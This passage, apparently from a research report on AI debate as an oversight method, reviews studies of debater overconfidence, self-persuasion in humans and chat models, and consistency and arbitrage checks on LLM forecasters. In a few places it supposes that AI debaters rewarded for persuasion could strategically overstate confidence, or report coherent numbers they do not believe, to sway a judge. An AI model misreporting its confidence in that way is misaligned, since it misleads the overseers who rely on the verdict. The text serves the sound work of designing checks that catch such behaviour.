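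When a model defended its answer against an objection, its confidence did not fall. When it conceded, it often became more confident in the opponent's answer than it had been in its own. Some of that increase is reasonable, because debate corrected far more answers than it made wrong. The steady confidence after a defense is harder to justify. If the two models' errors were independent, their initial accuracies would imply that Qwen3 was right in about 60% of their disagreements and DeepSeek-R1 in about 40%. Learning that the other model disagrees should therefore lower either model's confidence considerably. A model that defends its answer has presumably found the objection weak, which would restore some of that confidence, but probably not always all of it.

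Vamosi instructed the first speaker to be more self-confident, because in early trials the models had doubted themselves and taken much longer to respond. Vamosi did not run the experiment without that instruction, so it is unclear how much of the confidence came from the prompt.

Both models were more likely to change their answer when the opponent stated a higher confidence. They may have been responding to the number, or the more confident objections may have been better. If a higher stated confidence is persuasive in itself, a debater rewarded for persuasion can gain by strategically overstating its confidence. An experimenter could test this by keeping the objection fixed and changing only the stated confidence.

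### Confidence that persists, and confidence that helps

The models in that experiment come from early 2025. *More Debate, Same Evidence* tested a newer one, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three copies of the model played a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim in 1,950 examples from six datasets. They answered independently, read each other's arguments and then answered again.

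An agent's confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with its confidence in the first, but only 0.10 with whether its answer was correct. Reading each other's arguments slightly improved how well the agents' confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher confidence 53.5% of the time before the exchange and 60.6% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing.

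The agents kept roughly the confidence they started with, which isn't necessarily a fault. They were copies of one model reading the same evidence, and their second-round arguments added little. The median distance in meaning between a new argument and what the agents had already written was 0.068, where zero means no new content. With so little new information, a well-calibrated agent would hardly have changed its confidence either. But these agents' initial confidence had almost nothing to do with whether they were right, and repeating the same arguments couldn't fix that. Their errors were also strongly correlated, so one agent's agreement supported another's answer much less than an independent opinion would have.

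Training can make confidence more useful. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* starts from an earlier mathematical result about copies of a model that revise their answers by counting everyone's answers equally. Individual agents may change their minds, but on average their belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next. If agents instead give more weight to more confident answers, and more confident answers are more often right, the average belief in the correct answer rises.

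To meet the second condition, the researchers trained two small models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer. The reward combined a term for being correct with a logarithmic score for the confidence. Five copies of a model then debated for five rounds, seeing each other's answers and confidences. The experiment used eight sets of test results, two of which covered parts of a third.

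The trained debaters beat ordinary debate in all sixteen comparisons and a simple majority vote without debate in fifteen, though some gains were tiny. On school mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy was 91.0% with trained confidence, compared with 90.8% with a majority vote and 84.7% with ordinary debate. Llama gained more over the majority vote on a set of graduate-level science questions, where its accuracy was 35.2% with trained confidence, 29.0% with a majority vote and 31.6% with ordinary debate.

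Some of that improvement could have come from extra training of any kind, so the researchers trained other copies to pick the best answer from a discussion, without rewarding accurate confidence. When both groups started from equally varied answers, the copies trained on confidence did better in fifteen of sixteen comparisons, usually by a point or two.

The mathematical guarantee requires confidence to track correctness, which it barely did in the GPT-5.5 panel. The training also doesn't carry over directly to debaters with opposed interests, because it rewarded agents for correct answers and accurate confidences, not for defeating one another.

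## Being given a side raises confidence: human debaters and chat models

People who argue for an assigned side tend to become more confident in it, even when they know it was chosen at random. Two opponents can therefore state confidences that total more than 100% even if neither intends to mislead. Chat models are similarly biased towards answers that appear to be their own.

### Sides drawn at random

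Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, measured this effect at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had debated for more than two years on average. In each round, the organisers announced a motion, randomly assigned teams to argue for it (the proposition) or against it (the opposition), and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Debaters filled in one survey just before the hour-long debate and another just after it, before they heard the result.

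For one question, debaters gave the probability that the proposition would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion, held in other rooms. The answer reflects only how strong the debater thinks each side's case is, not the debater's own skill. Other questions were about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, debaters gave the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.

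The researchers picked answers at random and awarded each debater a prize with probability one minus the answer's Brier score, so debaters had the best chance of winning if they answered honestly. The prize was €30 at the in-person competitions and either €5 or €50 online.

After the 15 minutes of preparation, proposition debaters rated the proposition's chances 5.9 percentage points higher than opposition debaters did. Their factual beliefs differed by 7.2 points, although the two groups had held the same beliefs, on average, at the start of the competition.

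The 5.9-point gap is also the average amount by which the two sides' confidences add up to more than 100%. If proposition debaters give the proposition 53% and opposition debaters give it 47%, each group gives its own side 53%, for a total of 106%. Prasad and Nguyen's language models had much higher totals, but they were estimating their own chances of winning, which also depend on skill.

Private evidence does little to justify the gap. Debaters thought of almost one more argument on average for their own side than for the other, but they knew they had been looking for such arguments. Someone who allowed for this one-sided search would give the extra arguments less weight. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the imbalance in arguments accounts for 44% of the gap in confidence and 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. These estimates assume that nothing else influenced both the arguments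 a debater found and what the debater believed.

### An hour of debate did not close the gap

Both sides heard the same arguments during the debate, which should have brought their opinions closer together. At the online competitions, the only ones where debaters answered the confidence question twice, the gap was 6.9 points before the debate and 7.9 points after it. The total therefore went from about 107% to about 108%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

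The debaters had listened to the other side, as the average number of arguments they could list for it rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The effect of their own politics on their factual beliefs shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4, while the effect of the assigned side fell only from 7.2 to 5.1. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that an hour of arguing kept reinforcing the assigned side but not the debaters' politics, since many of them were arguing against their own leanings.

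Debaters could have deliberately exaggerated their answers, because small exaggerations cost very little under the payment rule. Someone who believes 50% and says 53% lowers the chance of winning by 0.09 percentage points, worth less than 5 cents when the prize is €50. The confidence gap was smaller with the €50 prize than with the €5 prize (5.0 points compared with 9.0), but this difference could be due to chance, and the gap in factual beliefs did not shrink.

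Still, most of the shift was probably sincere. The debaters had little to gain by exaggerating, since their answers had no effect on who won. At the online competitions, a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs also remained on the second day, after most of the debaters had moved on to other motions.

Debaters with more than the median experience had a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but their confidence gap was no smaller. The debating community evidently knows about the effect but still shows it, since competition judges, who are experienced debaters themselves, predicted an average confidence gap of 7.7 points online, close to the actual 7.2.

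### Debaters' estimates of their own chances

The excess is larger when people estimate their own chances. Meer and Van Wesep (2007), in *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, compared US college debaters' predictions with the results of their rounds. On average, the debaters gave themselves about a 65% chance of winning, so the estimates of two typical opponents would add up to about 130%. More experienced debaters predicted more accurately but were still overconfident. The average total alone might not show this improvement.

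The excess is larger partly because people estimating their chances in a contest think mostly about themselves. Rose (2007) describes students who expected to compete one-on-one at trivia. When the category was easy, such as TV sitcoms, they were severely overoptimistic because they considered how well they would do and largely ignored their opponent. On hard topics, the same habit makes both competitors too pessimistic, and their confidences can total less than 100%.

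Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism*, point out that this egocentrism may have a rational basis, since people usually know more about themselves than about their opponents. But a competitor who knows a topic is easy also knows it is easy for the opponent. An overseer who tested debaters only on easy topics would get a higher average total confidence than if the same debaters were tested on a mix of easy and hard topics.

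### One lawsuit, read from two sides

Debaters prepare different arguments, so they never have quite the same evidence. In a series of bargaining experiments, people on opposite sides read exactly the same file and still formed different expectations.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both students in a pair read the same 27-page file and predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading it, with a reward for coming close. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the pairs that received no further help, plaintiffs predicted an average of $21,783 more than defendants did.

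The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, and each student lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. Across all the pairs, the students' predictions had differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

Comparing the two sides' dollar predictions works in the same way as the adding-up check, although the predictions don't have to add up to anything. The students had the same evidence about the same award and were randomly assigned their roles, so a large average difference between the sides must come from how they used the evidence.

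An earlier experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), tested whether the bias arises during reading. Some participants learned their role before they read the file and others afterwards. Predictions diverged more among those who knew their role as they read. Babcock and Loewenstein's review of this work, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. The size of the effect is less certain, since a 2019 replication found an effect on predictions less than half as large (0.39 standard deviations compared with 0.93).

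To test a remedy, the 1997 experiment also had students in about half the pairs list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. In these pairs, the average difference in predictions fell to $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier work by Babcock and colleagues, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent but thought they were immune.

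### How sincere overconfidence can pay

If confident people are more persuasive, a reward for persuasion could raise people's private confidence as well as the confidence they express in public. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave participants a demanding test and then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. This half privately rated their performance more highly than the other half did. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar increase, and found that the added confidence made people more persuasive.

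In *Absolute Versus Relative Success* (2021), Soldà, Ke and two colleagues tested whether such confidence helps people in a negotiation. Pairs drawn from 298 university students earned a prize together and then bargained over an unequal division of it. The researchers gave participants noisy information about their contributions, which made some more confident than others for reasons outside their control. Confident negotiators did better than their partners but earned less money overall, and the pairs as a whole were also worse off.

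Negotiators in that experiment could benefit from confidence without lying, since one who received undeservedly good news could sincerely demand a larger share. The joint loss might discourage overconfidence among people who care about their total earnings, but AI debaters with zero-sum rewards have no joint earnings to lose. If confidence sways the judge, training would reward debaters for the advantage it gives them over their opponents, and whoever relies on the verdict would be worse off.

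The debating competitions provide only weak evidence of a similar advantage. Debaters whose beliefs before the competition happened to fit their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Chat models and their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a chat model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options as the answer, presented either as the model's own reply or in the user's message along with the question. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct, and repeated this for every option.

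The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was right, a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and ran a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On average, every model was more confident in answers presented as its own.

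| Measure of confidence | Average increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Verbal rating | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the average for verbal ratings. Individual models ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama model to 46.1 for the larger Qwen model. The effect also appeared on school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and exam questions without listed options, with averages of about 8 to 20 points.

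The two versions differed in wording as well as apparent author. When asking for a percentage, the researchers referred to "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which may explain some of the increase.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. That inference is reasonable when the model chose the answer, since a chosen answer is more likely to be right than an arbitrary one. In the multiple-choice test, however, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three quarters of those answers were wrong. An AI debater with an assigned side is in much the same position, because the assignment is not evidence of which side the model would have chosen.

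Exactly one of the four options was correct, so a model's confidences in them should have totalled 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was roughly 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. A single model can therefore fail the adding-up check without an opponent, and an overseer can't assume that a debater who gives its own side 80% would give the other side 20%. Two copies of a model might each state 80% for opposite sides without disagreeing, because each would give 80% to whichever side it was assigned. Asking each debater for its confidence in both sides would reveal this.

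The proposed remedy presents the model's answer as if a user had supplied it, then asks the model for a confidence. It requires no retraining, and it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 10 to 26 points, depending on the measure. But the totals stayed well above 100%, and confidence still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Much of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and changing how the answer is presented doesn't undo that training.

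### How similar are people and models?

Unlike the human debaters, the chat models had no time to build a case and no reason to want to win. Their confidence rose in answers they had not argued for, with no opponent and no judge to persuade, so neither lopsided arguments nor a wish to persuade can explain the increase. The human and model results are similar mostly in that confidence rose in both.

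Debating models may be subject to both effects. They write speeches for one side, which gives them one-sided arguments, and those speeches appear in the conversation as their own. Considering the opposing case helped both the students and Prasad and Nguyen's models, which fits the idea that one-sided arguments contribute to overconfidence in both. But the prompt could have lowered the models' confidence for other reasons, such as a general tendency to sound less certain when asked about failure.

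An experiment could separate the explanations by asking a model for the probability that the proposition will win at three points: before it learns its side, after it learns its side, and after it writes a speech. The increase in confidence should appear at the second point if the assigned side alone causes it, but mostly at the third if arguments do. Showing the finished speech to a fresh copy of the model as a user's work would then test how much of the remaining confidence depends on whose speech it appears to be.

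## Checking forecasts against each other before the outcome is known

The chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested failed the adding-up check even when they had no opponent. Forecasting researchers test for this kind of failure by asking one model several logically related questions about the future and checking whether a single probability distribution could have produced all the answers. They can do this years before the events happen.

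*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checking a model's answers against each other when people can't grade them. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team can't win the tournament without doing so. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which.

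Researchers asked two OpenAI models for the probability of each of 175 events and, separately, for the probability of each event not happening. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by more than 20 percentage points in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. Random variation explains only a little of this. In a similar test with reworded questions, it accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies.

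A model can fail such checks and still perform very well. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, but it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions.

### From a question to a set of related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated the process in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They start with a base question, such as whether Switzerland will hold a national referendum on joining the European Union before 2028. A language model writes the negated question, including the rules for settling it, and a second model call rejects the pair if one question isn't the negation of the other. For checks that combine two events, a model first rates how relevant the events are to each other, to avoid pairing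 unrelated ones such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

The forecaster then answers each question in a separate query, so it can't subtract its previous answer from 100%. Finally, a formula converts the answers into a violation score.

There are ten checks. In the four below, F(P) is the probability that the forecaster states for event P.

| Check | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
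| Negation | An event and its negation total 100% | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Consequence | If P guarantees Q, then Q is at least as likely as P | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| And | The chance of both events lies within the limits set by their separate chances | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
| Conditional | The chance of both events is the chance of P times the chance of Q given P | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |

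For example, a forecaster that gives rain an 80% chance and wind a 70% chance must give both together a chance between 50% and 70%. If it also gives wind a 75% chance when it rains, the conditional check requires the chance of both to be exactly 60%.

The adding-up check for debaters has the same form as the negation check, with the opponent's confidence in place of F(not P).

### How much a trader could gain

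De Finetti's bookmaker bets at fixed prices, so he could increase his profit without limit by betting more. To get a finite score, Paleka and colleagues imagine a market whose prices move as someone trades. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p gains ln p − ln q dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is the largest gain the trader can guarantee. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) keep prices fixed and limit the total stake, which lets them find the profit by linear programming.

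Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability a and its negation probability b. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are coherent. The trader's total gain is

2 ln p − ln a − ln(1 − b) if the event happens, and

2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln b if it doesn't.

Raising p increases one gain and reduces the other, so the guaranteed gain is largest when they are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives

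V(a, b) = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit is zero when a and b add up to 1. For 50% and 60%, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which total 0.995, so the profit is about 0.01, or one cent. Paleka and colleagues count any set of forecasts with a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

In Prasad and Nguyen's cross-model debates, the average closing bet was about 83%. If two opponents both state 83%, each square root is 0.376 and the trader's profit is about 57 cents, or 57 times the threshold. The trader makes this profit by moving both prices down to 50%. Whichever debater wins, the trader loses 51 cents on the winner and gains $1.08 on the loser.

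The profit rises roughly with the square of the excess over 100%, so confidences of 50% and 51% score only 0.0001. It is also larger when the probabilities are closer to certainty. Confidences of 99% and 11% total 110%, as do 50% and 60%, but the first pair scores 0.057.

Paleka and colleagues also use a frequentist measure, which asks whether random error could explain the discrepancy. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event happens. Such a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its negation would rarely total exactly 100% if it ran separate simulations for each. The measure divides the discrepancy by the amount of random error to expect:

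|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The small constant prevents division by zero. A forecaster fails if its score is above 0.129, a limit that purely random error would exceed about 1% of the time. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a score of 0.143, just over the limit, and two forecasts of 83% give 1.24.

### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared violation scores with Brier scores on two sets of questions whose answers were known by September 2024. One had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 that they generated from news articles. They tested 15 forecasters, which used different prompts and versions of eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of related questions. These models are now far behind current ones.

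Even o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from the news.

The table shows the correlation between each check's average arbitrage profit and the Brier score across forecasters. A correlation near 1 means the less coherent forecasters were also less accurate, and one near 0 means coherence was almost unrelated to accuracy.

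| Check | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase (two wordings get the same probability) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or (P and Q have the same total as "both" and "either") | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Or (the chance of either event lies within the limits set by their separate chances) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
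| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was clearly the most informative. The negation check, which resembles adding up two debaters' confidences, tracked accuracy on only one of the two sets of questions.

These correlations are imprecise. Even with 15 independent forecasters, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison had fewer independent forecasters than that, because the researchers left out any that were less accurate than one that always forecasts 50%, and several of the rest were the same model with a different prompt. The correlations may also reflect general ability, since error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score almost as strongly (0.55 and 0.38) as the ten checks combined.

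A correlation across forecasters can help an overseer choose between them, but it doesn't show how accurate any particular forecast is. A forecaster that always says 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, even though its forecasts contain no information about the outcomes.

The checks are most useful before outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028, including the one about Switzerland, and built 3,000 sets from them. Nobody will be able to calculate GPT-4o's Brier score on all these questions for more than a year, but it has already failed the negation check on 49% of its pairs.

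### Repairing incoherent forecasts

The trader's final prices are themselves coherent forecasts. For stated probabilities of 50% and 60%, they are about 45% and 55%. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model a question and related ones, then replaces the model's answer with the trader's price. It can repeat the process on its own repaired answers, and it doesn't retrain the model.

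Four rounds of repair for negation on GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for the news questions reduced the average profit on the negation check from 0.036 to 0.004. But the average profit rose from 0.062 to 0.131 on the conditional check, which the repair didn't target, and from 0.006 to 0.035 on the And check. The Brier score got worse, from 0.185 to 0.201.

Two other repairs improved the Brier score. Making forecasts for reworded questions agree brought it to 0.175. The other repair required a forecast to equal the weighted average of what it would be if a second event did or didn't happen. This brought the score to 0.173 and also reduced violations on most other checks. Overall, the researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on checks they had not targeted. They tried only a few combinations because repairing all ten checks to a depth of four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

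Repair can reduce accuracy even though the trader is certain to profit, because that profit guarantees only a better total logarithmic score for the question and its negation together. The researchers scored only the original question. If a model answers negated questions less accurately, combining its two answers can improve the negated forecast and worsen the original one. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster using the newer GPT-5.1 had this weakness, with a Brier score of 0.152 on original questions and 0.176 on their negations.

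Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Large negation discrepancies fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but large differences between answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Rewarding debaters when their confidences add up to 100% should bring the totals closer to 100%, but it won't necessarily make the confidences more accurate. Two debaters can earn the full reward by each stating 50% in every debate, which would make their reports useless to an overseer deciding whom to believe.

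### Newer forecasters

Yuan and colleagues tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. It still broke the negation rule, which requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1. The mean squared discrepancy was 0.047, so the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points.

They explain why such errors are hard to fix. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes these forecasts coherent is to set both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast worse, even though it was exactly right.

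The forecaster's written reasoning may show which number deserves more trust. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them. The training rewarded accuracy, penalised incoherence and discouraged large changes. They compared the trained model with several alternatives, using the original forecasts as the baseline.

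| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in adding-up errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts coherent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles the numbers without seeing the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 revises the forecasts after reading the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% |
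| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

GPT-5.1 produced perfectly coherent but less accurate forecasts when it saw only the numbers, and more accurate but still incoherent ones when it read the reasoning. Removing the penalty for incoherence did not significantly change the trained model's accuracy, but removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. This suggests that a debate judge would learn more from the arguments behind two conflicting confidences than from forcing them to total 100%.

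Training on actual outcomes can make forecasts more coherent even without a reward for coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions drawn from the news. Their reward combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score, and the trained model did much better on consistency checks of its long-term forecasts.

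Training for coherence may sometimes also improve accuracy. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), training a model against a simulated trader nearly eliminated its negation errors and made it more accurate about facts than a control model. Adjusting an untrained model's numbers raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on negated pairs but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on reworded ones, where the adjustment pulled near-chance estimates further from the truth.

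Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on consistency checks involving mutually exclusive outcomes and outcomes that imply one another. Results may depend heavily on how researchers ask, since Andrews and Sarkar found that a model was more coherent when it judged an event and its complement in one query instead of two.

### One model asked twice and two opponents asked once

When one model answers a question and its negation, it has no side to defend and usually has the same information both times. If the two probabilities add up to something too far from 1 to be random error, at least one of them is wrong.

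Web search complicates this a little because each query can return different articles. Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the squared negation error of Yuan and colleagues' forecaster by 76%, so most of that error came from variation between runs. An overseer who asks each debater for its confidence only once may also be measuring a lot of noise.

Two opponents differ in more important ways. They may have seen different evidence, and arguing for a side can raise their confidence in it. In the earlier example with two private clues, Alice and Bob are honest and calibrated, yet their total is 160% in 16% of debates and 40% in another 16%. The arbitrage profit is 0.45 in both cases, so it averages 0.14 over all debates, or 14 times the failure threshold. For opponents, the average total is a fairer test than the average violation score, because totals that are too high and too low cancel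 out while violation scores do not.

An overseer can combine the two approaches by asking each debater, in separate queries, for the probability that each side is correct. The excess then splits into two parts:

excess = average amount by which each debater's own two numbers exceed 100% + average disagreement between the debaters about each side.

Suppose each debater gives its own side 80%, so the two confidences add up to 60 points more than 100%. If each also gives the other side 80%, the debaters agree with each other but neither is coherent, so the whole excess comes from incoherence. If each gives the other side 20%, both are coherent and the whole excess comes from disagreement. If each gives the other side 40%, incoherence accounts for 20 points and disagreement for 40.

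The incoherent part is the kind of error that Paleka and colleagues measure. Different evidence doesn't justify it unless the evidence changed between queries. The disagreement could come from different evidence, from the assigned roles or from deliberate exaggeration. A debater that privately gives its own side a 50% chance can still report coherent numbers by claiming 80% for its side and 20% for the other.

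## Betting against fifteen language models' stock forecasts

A forecaster can pass every check that compares two forecasts at a time and still give an impossible set. Suppose it gives each of three candidates for one office a 40% chance of winning. Any two total 80%, which is possible, but all three total 120%. Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules, so their checks can miss errors that break none of the ten. Andrews and Sarkar instead take all of a model's answers together and calculate the largest guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against them.

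### How to find the best bets

The calculation starts with a list of possible outcomes, detailed enough to settle every event the model forecast. The bettor then chooses a stake on each event, with the stated probability as the price, as in de Finetti's bets. A negative stake means selling the bet instead of buying it. For any choice of stakes, the bettor can work out the gain or loss in each outcome, and the worst of these is the guaranteed profit. The best stakes make that worst result as large as possible:

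profit = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. With the total stake limited in this way, finding the best bets is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

With two opposing claims, no software is necessary. If both debaters state 83%, the bettor sells each of them a bet that pays 50 cents if that debater is right. Each bet costs 41.5 cents, so the bettor takes in 83 cents, pays out 50 and keeps 33. In general, if the stated probabilities are a and b, the profit is

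|a + b − 1| / 2,

or half the gap from 100%. The logarithmic measure in the previous section gives 0.57 for the same pair, but only because it uses a different scale.

The linear program's number is easier to interpret because it also equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured as the largest change to any single probability. If two opposing debaters are each 83% confident, the nearest coherent forecast is 50% each, a change of 33 points.

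If some coherent forecast is within 5 points of every stated probability, the bettor can't guarantee a profit of more than 5 cents. At that forecast's prices, the bettor's average gain according to the forecast would be zero. The stated prices differ from those prices by at most 5 cents per dollar, and the bettor stakes at most $1, so the average gain at the stated prices is at most 5 cents. The guaranteed profit can't be larger than this average. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that the best bets always reach this limit.

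Andrews and Sarkar give an example with three events, measuring a stock's daily return in standard deviations of its recent returns. A model gave a 40.00% chance of a fall of up to one standard deviation, a 38.33% chance of a rise of less than one, and an 81.67% chance that the return would be in one of those two ranges. The first two probabilities add up to only 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the third. A bettor uses these probabilities as prices for bets that pay $1 per unit, buying a third of a unit on each of the two ranges for a total of 26.11 cents and selling a third of a unit on the combined range for 27.22 cents. If the return is within the combined range, one of the bets the bettor bought pays 33.3 cents, which covers the payment due on the bet the bettor sold. Otherwise, none of the bets pays out. The bettor keeps 1.11 cents in both cases. The nearest coherent forecast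 raises each of the first two probabilities by 1.11 points and lowers the third by 1.11.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) argues that a test of this kind is complete, meaning that it detects any incoherence in the model's answers. If the linear program returns zero, de Finetti's theorem implies that some probability distribution fits all of them. The guarantee doesn't extend to questions the model hasn't answered. Adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it, so a model that is coherent on fourteen events may be incoherent once a fifteenth is added.

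### Large differences in coherence, small differences in accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks on each, for 100 stock-days. They gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the stock's name, and asked it to forecast the next one. They divided possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and counted every combination of one, two or three ranges as an event, which made 14 events. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users. The fifteen models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash as well as smaller open models.

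The open model GPT-OSS-120B had an average profit of 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. The profit was at least one cent on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. At the other end, Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of 0.1994, nearly a hundred times as much. A forecaster that answered 50% to all 14 questions would score 0.25, since its four single ranges would total 200%. It would still pass every negation check, so testing a richer set of events catches incoherence that those checks miss.

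Brier scores varied much less, from 0.1966 to 0.2157, partly because next-day returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the shape of the curve would score about 0.205, near the middle of that range. Andrews and Sarkar could reliably tell the two models apart by their incoherence in 101 of the 105 pairs, but by their accuracy in only 32.

More coherent models were also generally more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.91, a much closer relationship than Paleka and colleagues found when they combined all ten of their checks. But every forecast was about stock returns, and more capable models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. Some of the models finished training after the test dates, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. That can make a model both accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation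 without showing that coherence is a sign of good forecasting.

Incoherence increased when events had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events at eight but chose some sets in which the forecasts for joint events had to add up to the forecast for a single event. The profit was higher in those sets, by about 0.001 for events linking two stocks and 0.002 for events linking two days. They also asked about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, and nobody can score even the earliest of these forecasts until late 2027.

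### Irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar then varied their questions to GPT-OSS-120B. In one experiment they added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes made the model significantly less coherent, and some increased the profit about tenfold. Coherence fell most when the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, and when the person said they felt really optimistic. Even a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect.

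A pull towards 70% could explain part of this. The same note accompanied every question, including questions about an event and its opposite. Suppose the model's answers to such a pair would have been 30% and 70% without the note, and the note moves each a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 34% and 70%, which total 104%.

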